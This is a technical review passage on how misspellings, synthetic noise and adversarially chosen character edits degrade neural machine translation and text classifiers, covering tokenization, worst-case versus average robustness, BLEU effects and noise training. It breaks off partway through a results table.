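# Misspellings and Character Noise in Machine Translation and Text Models: Ordinary Errors and Adversarial Edits

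## How translation models read text, and what kinds of error they meet

Neural machine translation (NMT) uses a neural network trained on pairs of sentences in two languages. A text classifier is a related network that gives a text a label, such as "positive" or "negative" for a film review. Developers train both mostly on clean, edited prose, but users make typing mistakes. From 2017 on, researchers found that a misspelling most readers would barely notice could ruin a translation or reverse a label. Some studied ordinary errors, while others looked for the error that would do the most damage to a given model. Much of the later work bears on whether a model that tolerates ordinary errors also withstands deliberately chosen ones, and vice versa.

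### From letters to numbers

A neural network does arithmetic, so text must first be turned into numbers. A program called a tokenizer cuts the text into units, or tokens, and looks each one up in a fixed list, the vocabulary. *TokSuite* (Altıntaş, Ehghaghi and colleagues, 2025), which compares fourteen language models that differ only in their tokenizers, describes the remaining steps. Each vocabulary entry has an integer ID, which points to a row in a table. The row holds that entry's vector, a long list of numbers set by training. The ID doesn't encode spelling, so "doctor" and "doctors" start out as unrelated as "doctor" and "banana", and only training brings their vectors together.

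*Neural Machine Translation of Rare Words with Subword Units* (Sennrich, Haddow and Birch, 2015) describes how a typical translation model of the time used the vectors. An encoder reads the sentence in both directions and produces a new vector for each position that reflects the word and its surroundings. A decoder then produces the translation one word at a time. At each step it takes a weighted sum of the encoder's vectors, with more weight on the source positions that matter for the next word, and combines that sum with the words it has already produced. A classifier replaces the decoder with a final layer that turns the vectors into one score per label.

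In a translation model, a damaged source word can disrupt every decoder step that puts weight on it, and a wrong output word then affects the choice of the next. A classifier makes only one decision, which the damage may or may not change.

### Three ways to cut up a word

The oldest approach gives every word its own entry in the model's vocabulary. Sennrich and colleagues put the usual limit at 30,000 to 50,000 words, and a plain word-level model replaces all other words with a single unknown-word symbol. Developers tried to fix this by looking up unknown words in a bilingual dictionary, but that does little for typos, which dictionaries don't list.

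Byte-pair encoding (BPE), a compression method that Sennrich and colleagues adapted to words, starts with a vocabulary of single characters plus a marker for the end of a word. It counts all adjacent pairs in the training text, merges the most frequent pair into a new symbol, and repeats this as many times as the designer has specified. Common words end up whole, while rare ones stay in pieces called subword tokens. In the paper's toy example, the words "low", "lowest", "newer" and "wider" produce four merges: r with the end marker, l with o, lo with w, and e with the word-final r. These merges build the unseen word "lower" from two useful pieces, "low" and "er". The typo "lowre" instead becomes "low", "r", "e" and a separate end marker, and "lwoer" becomes "l", "w", "o" and "er".

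A character convolutional network (charCNN) keeps the word as a unit but computes its vector from the letters. In the version that Kim, Jernite and colleagues (2015), in *Character-Aware Neural Language Models*, introduced, every character has a small vector of its own, and a set of filters slides along the word. Each filter covers a fixed number of characters, its width *w*, and contributes one number to the word's vector:

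$$y=\max_i \tanh\big(\langle C[i:i+w-1],\,H\rangle+b\big)$$

Here *C* holds the character vectors side by side, *H* is the filter and *b* is a constant. The inner product is large when the letters under the filter resemble the pattern the filter has learned. Because the formula keeps only the maximum, the pattern counts wherever it occurs in the word. *Synthetic and Natural Noise Both Break Neural Machine Translation* (Belinkov and Bisk, 2017) uses a translation model of this kind with 1,000 filters, each six characters wide.

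The rows below show how these inputs differ when two letters in a word are swapped. The subword and byte rows come from Altıntaş and colleagues. The others follow from the definitions and use a hyphen to mark the edge of the word.

| Input unit | "doctor" | "doctro" |
|---|---|---|
| Whole words | doctor | unknown-word symbol |
| Subwords (GPT-4o) | doctor | doct, ro |
| Subwords (Llama-3.2) | doctor | do, ct, ro |
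| Subwords (multilingual BERT) | doctor | doc, tro |
| Single bytes (ByT5) | d, o, c, t, o, r | d, o, c, t, r, o |
| charCNN, width 3 | -do, doc, oct, cto, tor, or- | -do, doc, oct, ctr, tro, ro- |

The whole-word model loses the word entirely, because it would receive "doctro" and "hosptial" as the same symbol. A subword model receives pieces whose vectors it learned from other words. In *Adv-BERT*, Sun, Hashimoto and colleagues (2020) give the example of "inspird" for "inspire", which the tokenizer of BERT, a Google model that many classifiers build on, cuts into "ins", "pi" and "rd". *Noisy Text Data* (2020) adds "natuee" for "nature", which becomes "nat", "ue" and "e", and "nat" is a word with an unrelated meaning. For the charCNN, three of the six three-letter windows survive the swap. No window survives whole when the filters are six characters wide, although one with four or five of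 its letters still in place can produce a fairly strong response.

Some misspellings don't follow this pattern. A tokenizer built from web text may contain "teh" as a single token because so many people type it. Multilingual BERT's tokenizer maps the correct Turkish word "ineğin" ("the cow's") to the unknown-word symbol, yet splits the misspelling "inekin" into two known pieces. An error can also do harm without splitting a word into pieces. Altıntaş and colleagues changed "week" to "weak" in a question about the number of days in a week, and 6 of their 14 models then got it wrong, though each word has its own token.

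A model that reads single bytes avoids fragmentation but still loses accuracy on noisy text. On the *TokSuite* questions with typing and scanning noise, the byte-level model lost 18% of its accuracy, compared with an average of 22% for all fourteen models. On English typos alone, it lost 17%, slightly more than the average of 15%.

### Natural errors, synthetic noise and adversarial edits

Natural errors are misspellings that people made in their own writing. Belinkov and Bisk collected examples from Wikipedia edit histories and texts by language learners, and found missing accents, wrong homophones, faulty verb endings and confusions such as z for s. These errors come from pronunciation and grammar as much as from typing mistakes, so they are hard to generate with a program.

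Synthetic noise consists of errors that a program generates at random. From "noise", Belinkov and Bisk's program makes "nosie" by swapping two neighboring letters, "nisoe" by shuffling the inner letters, "iones" by shuffling all of them, and "noide" by hitting an adjacent key. Researchers can generate any amount of synthetic noise, at any rate per word, for any language with an alphabet, but people rarely type some of the results, such as "iones".

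An adversarial edit is a character change that someone selects because it damages a particular model's output. It can look like any other error. For example, "nosie" could be a typing slip, a program's random swap or the result of a long search. A white-box attack searches for edits using the model's internal parameters and gradients (measures of how the model's error responds to small changes in its input), while a black-box attack searches without them. In *Combating Adversarial Misspellings with Robust Word Recognition*, Pruthi, Dhingra and Lipton (2019) cut a BERT classifier's accuracy from 90.3% to 45.8% with one chosen character edit per text.

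The harm a typo does depends partly on which word it is in. Sun and colleagues put keyboard typos into sentences from film reviews, which their BERT classifier labeled with 92.9% accuracy when clean. They used gradients to rank the words by influence on the output. One typo in the least influential word lowered accuracy to 91.7%, one in a randomly picked word to 86.1%, and one in the most influential word to 69.0%. The 86.1% figure probably exaggerates the harm of random typing, because the published algorithm tries candidate typos within the picked word until one flips the label. With ten typos, accuracy in the random-word test fell to 39.3%, well below the 50% expected from guessing between two labels, and random typing would be unlikely to cause that.

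All these errors occur in the text that a user gives to a trained model. In *On the Impact of Various Types of Noise on Neural Machine Translation*, Khayrallah and Koehn (2018) instead studied bad sentence pairs in the training data, such as mismatched or untranslated sentences.

### Average case and worst case

Two definitions of robustness correspond to the two attitudes toward error. Let *x* be a text with correct label *y*, and *f*(*x*) the model's answer. The permitted edits give a set *B*(*x*) of altered versions of the text, for example all those with one swap inside one word. Average-case robustness is accuracy when a random process *q* picks the altered version:

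$$A_{\text{avg}}=\mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\;\mathbb{E}_{\tilde{x}\sim q(x)}\;\mathbf{1}[f(\tilde{x})=y]$$

The symbol 𝔼 stands for an average, and the bracket equals 1 when the answer is right and 0 otherwise. Hendrycks and Dietterich (2019), in *Benchmarking Neural Network Robustness to Common Corruptions and Perturbations*, proposed a measure of this form for image classifiers, with snow, blur and the like in place of typos, and with *q* meant to approximate how often each corruption occurs in the world. Worst-case robustness replaces the inner average with a minimum, as Jones, Jia and colleagues (2020), in *Robust Encodings*, write it for typos:

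$$A_{\text{worst}}=\mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\;\min_{\tilde{x}\in B(x)}\;\mathbf{1}[f(\tilde{x})=y]$$

A text now counts as correct only if the model answers correctly on every permitted version of it. For translation, a quality score replaces the bracket, and the minimum is the lowest score any permitted edit can produce.

Suppose a review has 200 permitted edits, and two of them change the model's prediction from right to wrong. A random typo from this set causes an error 1% of the time, while an attacker who tests all 200 edits always succeeds. On a test set made up entirely of such reviews, the model would have 99% accuracy in the average case and 0% in the worst case.

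If the attacker has time to try only 50 of the 200 edits, picked at random, the chance of hitting at least one of the two harmful ones is about 44%. An experimenter who ran this weaker attack would therefore report about 56% accuracy for a model whose true worst-case accuracy is zero. As Jones and colleagues point out, accuracy under an incomplete search is only an upper bound on worst-case accuracy, and possibly a loose one. Complete searches soon become impossible. Jones and colleagues allow a typo in every word at once, so if each word of a ten-word sentence has 50 possible typos, the sentence has about 10<sup>17</sup> permitted versions. A certificate proves that no permitted edit can change the answer on a given input, so certificates can be used to calculate a lower bound on worst-case accuracy.

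The definitions of the two kinds of robustness imply that a model that withstands every edit in *B*(*x*) also withstands random draws from *B*(*x*), because a minimum can't exceed an average over the same set. This guarantee doesn't cover edits outside the set, so a model that is safe against every inner-letter swap may still fail on a missing accent. A model that withstands random draws may also fail on particular edits within the set, as the 200-edit review shows.

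Average-case and worst-case robustness are still loosely connected. *Adversarial Examples Are a Natural Consequence of Test Error in Noise* (2019), another work on images, describes both in terms of the error set, which is all the inputs the model gets wrong. Average-case robustness depends on how much of the randomly corrupted input falls inside that set, and worst-case robustness depends on whether any part of the set is within reach of the clean input. Shrinking the error set can therefore help with both, but an attacker can still succeed if even a small part of it remains within reach.

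### Scoring a translation

A sentence has many acceptable translations, so researchers can't just mark the output right or wrong. BLEU, the traditional score, measures how many of the output's word sequences, from one to four words long, also occur in a human reference translation. It runs from 0 to 100 and includes a penalty for output that is too short. BLEU gives no credit for a word that is almost right. If the reference is "the doctor arrived late" and the output is "the doctro arrived late", three of the four single words match, but only one of the three two-word sequences does, and none of the longer ones do.

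Sennrich and colleagues improved English–German translation by up to 1.1 BLEU by switching from whole words with a back-up dictionary to subwords. Swapping two letters in each longer word had a much larger effect on one of Belinkov and Bisk's German–English systems, lowering its score from 34.2 to 3.4 BLEU.

COMET is a newer score produced by a neural network trained on human quality ratings. The network takes the source sentence, the output and usually a reference, and predicts the rating a person would give. It can give a high score to a good paraphrase that BLEU would score low. But it also tokenizes its input, so a misspelling in the source or the output may affect the score as well as the translation.

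### How well people read scrambled words

Researchers often hold models to the standard of human readers, and Belinkov and Bisk open their paper with the best-known evidence for that standard, a text that spread online in September 2003. According to the text, research at Cambridge University had shown that the order of letters in a word doesn't matter as long as the first and last stay in place. Matt Davis, a language researcher at the MRC Cognition and Brain Sciences Unit in Cambridge, knew of no such research there. On his web page about the text, he traces the idea to a 1976 doctoral thesis at Nottingham by Graham Rawlinson, who reported that shuffling the middle letters had little or no effect on skilled readers' understanding.

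Letter order affects how fast people read. Rayner, White and colleagues (2006), in *Raeding wrods with jubmled lettres*, tracked the eye movements of thirty students who read eighty sentences with letter swaps in about 40% of the words. The students read normal sentences at 255 words a minute. Their speed fell to 227 when inner letters were swapped ("probelm"), a loss of 11%, to 189 with swaps at the end of words ("problme"), and to 163 with swaps at the beginning ("rpoblem"), a loss of 36%. They still answered comprehension questions accurately, though half of them said there were a few words they hadn't understood. Moving first or last letters therefore slows reading more than moving inner ones, though Belinkov and Bisk may be right that there seems to be no evidence that first and last letters must stay in place for comprehension. Replacing letters slows reading more than moving them.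 Rayner and colleagues cite earlier work in which replacements at least doubled reading times, and quadrupled them when a dissimilar letter replaced the first one.

Rayner and colleagues moved only neighboring letters, and the 2003 text is easy to read. Davis points out that 8 of the 15 words in one of its sentences are intact, mostly short grammatical words that preserve the sentence's structure, and that many of the other changes are small. A headline scrambled by the same rule, with "magltheuansr" for "manslaughter", is far harder to read.

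The effect of letter swaps also depends on the language. Velan and Frost (2007), in *Cambridge University versus Hebrew University*, flashed sentences word by word to Hebrew–English bilinguals and found that swaps had little effect in English but badly hurt performance in Hebrew. Sperduti and Moreo (2025), in *Typoglycemia under the Hood*, found that only 1,372 of the 1.09 million distinct words in the British National Corpus, or about 0.12%, become identical to another word when the order of their inner letters is ignored. Pairs such as "form" and "from" still appear in 2.5 million sentences, but BERT picked the right word from the clean surrounding words 97% of the time.

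People also miss many typos. Sun and colleagues gave ten readers three seconds to read each of 100 sentences containing one typo. On average, the readers noticed the typo in 20 sentences when it was in a random word and in 16 when it was in the word that mattered most to the classifier.

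## What happened when spelling errors were inserted into translation tests

Researchers can measure how misspellings affect translation by taking sentences that already have a reference translation, misspelling some of the words, and running both versions through the same model. Both versions share a reference, so any fall in BLEU comes from the errors. The size of the fall depends on the type and number of errors, and the early studies inserted far more than most people make.

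### Scrambled and random characters

Heigold, Neumann and van Genabith (2017), in *How Robust Are Character-Based Word Embeddings in Tagging and MT*, damaged clean text in three ways. Swaps exchanged neighboring characters with a fixed probability at each position, working from left to right through a word, so a letter could move several places. Flips replaced a character with one drawn at random from the whole character set, so "card" could become "car¿". Scrambles shuffled all the letters of a word except the first and last. The researchers chose synthetic noise because it is easy to produce and let them control the type and amount of error.

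The first experiments tested morphological tagging, in which a model labels each word with its part of speech and grammatical features such as number or tense. A tagger that read characters got about 95% of the labels right on clean English text, and about 80% when every word was scrambled or when swaps or flips were applied at a rate of 10% per character. MarMoT, an older tagger without a neural network, did 5% to 10% worse than the neural taggers on noisy text, so the weakness isn't limited to neural models.

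The translation tests used German news text and two German–English models, one that read BPE subwords and one that read characters. Both models output subwords. The table gives their BLEU scores.

| Test text | Subword input | Character input |
|---|---|---|
| Clean | 31.6 | 30.7 |
| Swaps at 5% | 19.8 | 25.0 |
| Flips at 5% | 16.1 | 21.7 |
| Every word scrambled | 3.6 | 5.4 |
| Mixture, half the sentences clean | 21.9 | 21.1 |

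The character model held up better against each type of noise, as one would expect, since a typo breaks a word into unfamiliar subwords. Heigold and colleagues don't explain why it scored slightly lower on the mixture, an odd result given that it was ahead on all three kinds of noise and less than a point behind on clean text.

The 5% rate applies to characters, so a larger share of words is damaged. Heigold and colleagues estimate that flipping characters at a rate of 10% puts a typo in every second word if words average six letters. A rate of 5% would damage about one word in four.

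In February 2017, they also gave Google Translate an English sentence about a restaurant bill. It translated the clean sentence perfectly. After a few character swaps, "on" became "no", which it translated as "nicht" ("not"), and it left "ot" and "ym" unchanged in the German. A human reader can correct these errors from context, but another swap turned $10.74 into "$ 1.074", and nobody could recover the original amount. Some noise destroys information, so even a perfect translator would score a little lower on the noisy text than on the clean text.

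Heigold and colleagues hold that a translator should convey what the writer meant, and they reject the idea that a faithful translation of a sentence with typos should also have typos. The same assumption underlies any test that scores the output against a clean reference.

### Belinkov and Bisk's tests on TED talks

Later in 2017, Belinkov and Bisk inserted errors that people had really made into transcripts of TED talks. The test sets had about 800 sentences in French, 1,400 in German and 1,000 in Czech, all to be translated into English.

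They tested three systems. Nematus is a translation toolkit whose published models read BPE subwords, and char2char reads and writes single characters. They used ready-made German and Czech models for both. They trained the third system, the charCNN with six-character filters, on other TED talks, and it is the only one they tested on French.

The four noise programs (swap, inner shuffle, full shuffle and keyboard typo) changed every eligible word, with a single swap or typo per word. Swaps and inner shuffles never moved the first or last letter, so they did not change words of fewer than four letters.

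The natural errors came from a look-up table for each language, which listed correct words with misspellings that people had made of them. The French table came from Wikipedia edit histories and had 65,156 words. The German table combined a smaller Wikipedia collection with texts by language learners and had 1,344 words. The Czech table came from essays by non-native writers and had 6,036 words. The average entry had between 2.5 and 2.7 misspellings. A program replaced every word in the test set that had an entry with one of its misspellings, chosen at random. The tables covered 41% of the words in the French test set, 40% in the German and 51% in the Czech.

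| Language and system | Clean | Natural errors | Swap | Inner shuffle | Keyboard typo | Full shuffle |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| French, charCNN | 42.54 | 17.42 | 10.52 | 9.71 | 8.26 | 1.71 |
| German, charCNN | 34.79 | 14.02 | 9.25 | 8.37 | 6.40 | 1.02 |
| German, char2char | 29.97 | 12.68 | 5.68 | 5.46 | 2.96 | 0.28 |
| German, Nematus | 34.22 | 10.68 | 3.39 | 5.16 | 0.61 | 0.29 |
| Czech, charCNN | 25.99 | 10.20 | 6.56 | 6.67 | 7.13 | 1.50 |
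| Czech, char2char | 25.71 | 11.42 | 3.90 | 4.24 | 2.88 | 0.25 |
| Czech, Nematus | 29.65 | 11.88 | 2.94 | 4.09 | 1.41 | 0.66 |

Every system lost more than half its score in every condition. The German charCNN fell from 34.79 to 14.02 with natural errors, to 9.25 with swaps and to 6.40 with keyboard typos. Nematus, the subword system, started at about the same level in German and fell further, to 10.68, 3.39 and 0.61. This agrees with Heigold's result that systems with character input degrade more gently, but the input unit isn't the only difference between these systems. Only the charCNN had trained on TED talks like those in the test. In Czech, Nematus had the highest score of the three on natural errors.

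Belinkov and Bisk also tested the models on a German version of the scrambled text about Cambridge University. A German speaker who had never seen the text translated it without trouble. Nematus copied most of the scrambled words into its output untranslated. Char2char's output repeated that Cambridge was "one of the most important features" of Cambridge, and charCNN produced English phrases about crude oil, recycling and "a cool cap". Neither kind of error earns credit under BLEU, but a user would notice untranslated German at once and might miss invented English if it were less absurd than this.

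The comparison with human readers rests on this one passage and one translator. Nobody asked people to translate the test sets, and some of the noise in them is much harder to read than the Cambridge text. For example, a keyboard typo replaces a letter, which slows readers more than moving one does. A person given German with a wrong letter in every word might also translate it badly.

### How much of the difference is dose

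Natural errors do the least harm in every row of the table. This alone doesn't show that models cope better with real misspellings than with random ones, because the conditions also differ in how much of the text is wrong. In German, the full shuffle changed 76.7% of the tokens (here, words and punctuation marks), swaps changed 51.1%, and natural errors changed 37.8%.

Belinkov and Bisk also tested the two ready-made German systems with each of these kinds of noise at nine lower levels, so the kinds of error can be compared at roughly equal levels. The swap scores in the 38% rows are interpolated from the scores at the two nearest levels.

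| Tokens changed | System | Natural errors | Swap | Full shuffle |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| About 15% | Nematus | 22.6 | 21.6 | 21.8 |
| About 15% | char2char | 21.4 | 21.0 | 19.8 |
| About 30% | Nematus | 13.9 | 12.2 | 11.5 |
| About 30% | char2char | 15.3 | 13.6 | 11.0 |
| About 38% | Nematus | 10.7 | 8.5 | 8.5 |
| About 38% | char2char | 12.7 | 10.8 | 8.4 |

At full strength, Nematus scored 7.3 BLEU higher on natural errors than on swaps. At an equal dose of 38%, the difference was about 2, and at 15% it was 1. Natural errors therefore seem milder mostly because there are fewer of them. Even fully shuffled words, which hardly anyone could read in isolation, did only slightly more damage to Nematus than real misspellings did, possibly because a subword model fails to recognize the word in either case.

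The number of words changed may also explain two other puzzling results. In German, keyboard typos did more harm than shuffling all the inner letters, although Belinkov and Bisk expected typos to be much easier because they leave most of the word intact. But the typos also altered short words, which the inner shuffle skipped. Nematus scored lower on swaps than on inner shuffles, although a swap is the smaller change. A four-letter word has only two inner letters, so a random shuffle leaves it unchanged half the time, while a swap changes it unless the two letters are the same.

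Even when natural errors and letter swaps change the same number of words, they tend to change different words. The German look-up table had only 1,344 entries but covered 40% of the test text, so many of the entries must have been very common words. Among words of more than four letters, it covered 25%. Natural errors therefore fell more often on short words such as articles and pronouns, which swaps of inner letters mostly couldn't change.

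### Why BLEU falls so fast

BLEU itself accounts for part of the steep decline. It combines the match rates for its four sequence lengths by taking their geometric mean, the fourth root of their product. Suppose that each misspelled word spoils just one word of the translation, that the spoiled words are scattered at random, and that everything else comes out as before. If *p* is the share of spoiled words, a sequence of *n* words survives with probability (1 − *p*)<sup>*n*</sup>, and the score becomes

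$$\text{BLEU}(p)\approx\text{BLEU}(0)\,\big[(1-p)^{1+2+3+4}\big]^{1/4}=\text{BLEU}(0)\,(1-p)^{2.5}$$

For Nematus in German, this gives 22.7 BLEU when 15.2% of the tokens are misspelled and 10.4 when 37.8% are. The measured scores with natural errors were 22.6 and 10.7. So BLEU could fall from 34 to 11 without misspelled words causing errors in the translation of neighboring words. The close match doesn't rule out such errors, because Nematus may have translated some misspelled words correctly and garbled some intact ones, with the two effects canceling out.

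The same formula gives 5.7 BLEU for Nematus with swaps at full strength, but the measured score was 3.4. With so many errors, the misspellings probably also harmed the translation of surrounding words. For char2char with natural errors at full strength, the formula gives 9.1, but the measured score was 12.7. The character model apparently translated some of the misspelled words correctly, which is more direct evidence for the advantage of character input than its lead over Nematus at full strength.

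### Ordinary error rates

The natural errors were ones people had really made, but they were far more frequent in the test than in ordinary writing. In *Patterns of misspellings in L2 and L1 English*, Flor, Futagi and colleagues (2015) counted the misspellings in 3,000 essays from the GRE, taken by graduate school applicants, and the TOEFL, taken by learners of English. The writers worked under time limits without a spell checker, and most weren't native speakers. They misspelled 2.74% of their words, and the average for each of the four writing tasks was between 2.25% and 3.46%. The German test with natural errors had almost 14 times the overall exam rate. Its sentences average about 19 words, so a typical one contained seven misspellings. At the exam writers' rate, there would be about one misspelling in every two sentences.

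When Belinkov and Bisk put natural errors in 3.7% of tokens, the lowest rate they tried, Nematus's score fell from 34.22 to 31.27 BLEU. That is a loss of 0.8 BLEU for each percentage point of misspelled words, which would come to about 2 BLEU at the exam writers' rate. Karpukhin, Levy and colleagues measured a similar loss with a newer model in *Training on Synthetic Noise Improves Robustness to Natural Noise in Machine Translation* (2019). The model's score fell from 34.20 to 32.73 when they misspelled 2.44% of the German tokens. A loss of 2 BLEU is worth preventing, since it is more than Sennrich and colleagues gained in English–German translation by switching to subwords, but it is much smaller than the loss with errors at full strength.

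Hurried typing can contain more errors. In *Observations on Typing from 136 Million Keystrokes*, Dhakal, Feit and colleagues (2018) asked 168,960 volunteers to copy sentences as quickly and accurately as they could. After the volunteers' own corrections, 1.17% of characters were still wrong. If errors struck each character independently, about 6% of five-letter words would contain one. The true share is probably lower, because errors tend to cluster. *How do people type on mobile devices?*, by Palin, Feit and colleagues, reports 2.3% uncorrected errors among 37,370 volunteers, which by the same calculation would affect up to 11% of words. At a similar rate, with natural errors in 11.4% of tokens, Nematus scored 25.4 BLEU, a loss of almost 9 points. People copying text in a speed test may check it less carefully than people who want a translation.

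The harm is also unevenly distributed, which an average score doesn't show. About 4% of the exam essays contained no misspellings, and weaker writers made more misspellings than stronger ones. *An Analysis of Source-Side Grammatical Errors in NMT* (2019), which deals with grammar mistakes, found that the share of sentences whose translation was unaffected more than halved with each additional error. Someone who makes three or four errors in a sentence is therefore much less likely to get an unaffected translation than someone who makes one, even if the average loss over all users is small.

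### What the misspellings were

Belinkov and Bisk checked about 40 of the German errors by hand. They classed 34% as phonetic, such as "Trozdem" for "Trotzdem" ("nevertheless"), which sounds the same. Another 32% were omissions, such as "Hausschue" for "Hausschuhe" ("slippers"). The rest included wrong verb forms, swapped letters ("Eltren" for "Eltern", "parents") and inserted letters. None of the four noise programs dropped letters, added letters or accounted for pronunciation, so they could have produced most of these errors only by chance.

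With only 40 examples, each percentage has a margin of error of about 15 points, and the categories overlap. "Trozdem" also omits a letter, and the missing h in "erfaren" (for "erfahren", "to experience"), which they counted as an omission, is silent. Flor and colleagues did not sort their own misspellings by cause for this reason, citing an earlier researcher who noted that "recieve" could be either a typing slip or a mistaken belief about the spelling. The sample is good enough to show that real errors differ from the synthetic ones, but not to determine how often a better noise program should produce each type. The difference matters more in training than in the equal-dose comparison above, because in Belinkov and Bisk's later experiments, models trained only on synthetic noise still did badly on natural errors.

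### Correcting the spelling first

Belinkov and Bisk tested whether a spell checker could fix the errors before translation. They put the texts with natural errors through Google Translate, then ran the original texts through Google's spell checkers, accepted the first suggestion for every error the checker found, and translated them again.

| Language | Clean | With natural errors | After spell-checking |
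|---|---|---|---|
| French | 43.3 | 16.7 | 21.4 |
| German | 38.7 | 18.6 | 25.0 |
| Czech | 26.5 | 12.3 | 11.2 |

Spell-checking recovered about a third of the loss in German and less than a fifth in French, but in Czech it lowered the score by a point. Belinkov and Bisk attributed the difference to grammar. The checker often had only one suggestion for a French or German error, but for Czech it tended to offer a long list of inflected forms, and the first was often wrong.

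They concluded that existing tools can't easily deal with natural errors. The test supports this for text in which 40% or 50% of the words are misspelled and nobody reviews the corrections. In ordinary text, a checker that uses context would have many more intact words to work with, and a person could choose from its suggestions. Flor and colleagues cite earlier work in which an automatic checker corrected a larger share of the errors in good essays than in poor ones. But a checker that only looks words up in a dictionary can't detect some errors. In the exam essays, about 13% of the misspellings were single real words used by mistake, such as "they" for "then". The French look-up table probably had a larger share, because wrong homophones and verb endings were among its main sources of error.

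### Errors inserted without context

The natural errors came from real writers, but the program inserted them without regard to the sentence. A learner might confuse two sounds and write "zieht" ("pulls") for "sieht" ("sees") in one sentence. Once that pair is in the table, the program can make the same substitution wherever "sieht" occurs, even where the learner would have spelled it correctly. The program also chose among a word's misspellings with equal probability, so a slip that one person made once was as likely to appear as a mistake that thousands make. The table allowed only single-word replacements, which excludes misplaced spaces such as "mor efun" for "more fun".

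In real writing, errors also depend on the writer and the word. Flor and colleagues found that a word's length and frequency strongly affect how often people misspell it, whereas the program misspelled a word whenever the table had an entry for it. People who make many spelling mistakes are also likely to use unusual grammar and vocabulary. The TED transcripts lacked these features because the program inserted its errors into fluent, edited prose.

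Inserting artificial errors allows a controlled comparison, because any drop in score must come from those errors. With text that people wrote with errors in it, a low score could also come from slang, bad grammar or an unusual topic. These experiments are therefore good evidence that misspellings cause bad translations and that the damage grows with their number. We can't reliably estimate from them how much quality a particular group of users loses, because that depends on error rates and habits that the tests didn't imitate.

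These tests also don't measure the worst case. Belinkov and Bisk's programs picked errors without consulting the model, so the scores measure average-case robustness at a very high error rate, even though the paper calls the noisy sentences adversarial examples. Nematus fell below 11 BLEU only when more than a third of the German tokens were misspelled. Edits chosen to do the most harm might have the same effect with far fewer misspellings, but tests with random noise can't establish how many.

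## Training on errors and changing the units the model reads

Researchers have tried two main ways to make the model itself more tolerant of misspellings. One is noise training, which adds errors to the training text so that the model learns what misspelled words mean. The other is to change the units the model reads, so that a typo alters less of the input or produces pieces that already appeared in the training text.

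The first results on noise training seem to conflict. Belinkov and Bisk found that training on synthetic noise barely helped a model handle natural errors. Two years later, Karpukhin and colleagues used only synthetic noise to recover half of the quality that a German–English model had lost to natural errors.

### Training on one kind of error at a time

Belinkov and Bisk trained their charCNN on a noisy copy of the training text instead of the original, using the same programs and look-up tables that made the test sets. They added noise to every eligible word. For mixtures of noise, a program picked one kind at random for each sentence. They called this black-box adversarial training, but it counts as noise training here because they chose the errors without using any information about the model. The table gives BLEU scores for German.

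| Training text | Clean | Swap | Full shuffle | Keyboard typo | Natural errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | 34.79 | 9.25 | 1.02 | 6.40 | 14.02 |
| Swap | 32.66 | 34.76 | 2.19 | 4.78 | 13.37 |
| Full shuffle | 33.65 | 33.44 | 33.56 | 3.00 | 14.47 |
| Keyboard typo | 32.87 | 10.13 | 1.16 | 33.28 | 13.88 |
| Natural errors | 25.79 | 8.20 | 0.93 | 4.80 | 34.59 |
| Shuffle + typo | 32.03 | 31.57 | 31.58 | 31.23 | 15.59 |
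| Shuffle + typo + natural | 31.29 | 30.93 | 30.04 | 29.81 | 31.60 |

Every model did well on the noise it had trained on and badly on most other kinds. Training on full shuffles also protected against swaps, since a swap is one of the possible shuffles, but training on swaps gave almost no protection against full shuffles. Neither kind of training helped with keyboard typos, which introduce letters that don't belong to the word.

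None of the synthetic noise helped much with natural errors. The model trained on shuffles and typos scored 15.59 BLEU on natural errors, only 1.6 more than the model trained on clean text. The same mixture gained 1.3 BLEU in French and lost 1.5 in Czech. Only the models whose training text included natural errors translated them well.

The score of 34.59 for training on natural errors is less impressive than it looks, because the training and test errors came from the same look-up table. The German table held roughly 3,400 misspellings, and the program used it to replace 37% of the 4 million words in the training text. The average misspelling therefore occurred more than 400 times in training, so a model could learn "Trozdem" as a second spelling of "Trotzdem". Belinkov and Bisk mention the overlap in a footnote and report that the share of test words missing from the training text was about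 the same as with clean text. This suggests the model had already been trained on most of the misspellings in the test, so the score doesn't measure how well it would handle new ones.

The look-up table probably also explains why this model lost 9 BLEU on clean text. The table replaced every listed word, so the training text hardly ever contained the correct spelling of some of the most common words in German. The model trained on shuffles and typos also had almost no intact words in its training text, yet it lost less than 3 BLEU. The errors in that text varied from one occurrence of a word to the next, so the model couldn't rely on memorizing two or three fixed strings.

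The model trained on all three kinds of noise scored about 30 or more in every column. To find out how one network could handle all three, Belinkov and Bisk looked at the weights in its filters. A filter that weights all six positions equally ignores the order of the letters. Training on shuffles produced filters close to this. Training on typos or natural errors produced much more uneven weights, and training on all three kinds of noise fell in between. They guess that different filters specialize in different kinds of noise. The measurements fit that guess, but they are averages over all 1,000 filters, so they would look much the same if every filter were moderately uneven.

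### Ignoring letter order by design

If training on shuffles teaches a network to ignore letter order, a designer could also build that in from the start. Belinkov and Bisk tried this with a model they called meanChar, which represents a word of *n* letters by the average of its character vectors *c*:

$$v=\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}c_i$$

The average doesn't depend on the order of the letters, so shuffling or swapping them can't affect the model. But "form" and "from" also get the same vector, so the model has to tell them apart by context. On clean text, meanChar scored 34.26 BLEU in French and 27.53 in German, 7 or 8 points below the charCNN. In Czech it scored 3.73, possibly because Czech words have so many inflected forms.

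MeanChar didn't help with other errors either. A wrong or missing letter moves the average to a value the model hasn't learned. In German, meanChar scored 3.34 on keyboard typos and 9.41 on natural errors, worse than the charCNN on both.

Noise training had erratic effects on meanChar. Shuffles don't change its input, so training on a mixture of shuffles and typos amounts to training with typos in half the sentences. In German, this mixture gave a much better score on typos than training with typos in every sentence (22.41 against 8.84). In French, it gave a much worse one (11.09 against 29.75). It's hard to see what property of the noise could cause this reversal, and some training runs may have gone badly.

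### A mixture with deletions and insertions

Karpukhin and colleagues also trained on TED talks, but they used a newer network, a charCNN followed by a transformer. Transformers, which underlie most current language models, let each position in a text draw on information from other positions. The program left each training word unchanged with a probability of 60%. Otherwise it made one of four edits, each with a probability of 10%: deleting a letter ("whle" for "whale"), inserting one ("wxhale"), substituting one ("whalz") or swapping two neighbors ("wahle"). It skipped one-letter words and generated new errors on every pass through the training text.

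They kept natural errors out of the training text altogether and inserted them only into the test text, at several rates.

| Language | Words misspelled | Clean training | Noise training | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| German | 0% | 34.20 | 33.53 | −0.67 |
| German | 2.44% | 32.73 | 32.95 | +0.22 |
| German | 9.72% | 27.93 | 31.32 | +3.39 |
| German | 39.36% | 12.49 | 23.34 | +10.85 |
| French | 0% | 39.61 | 39.94 | +0.33 |
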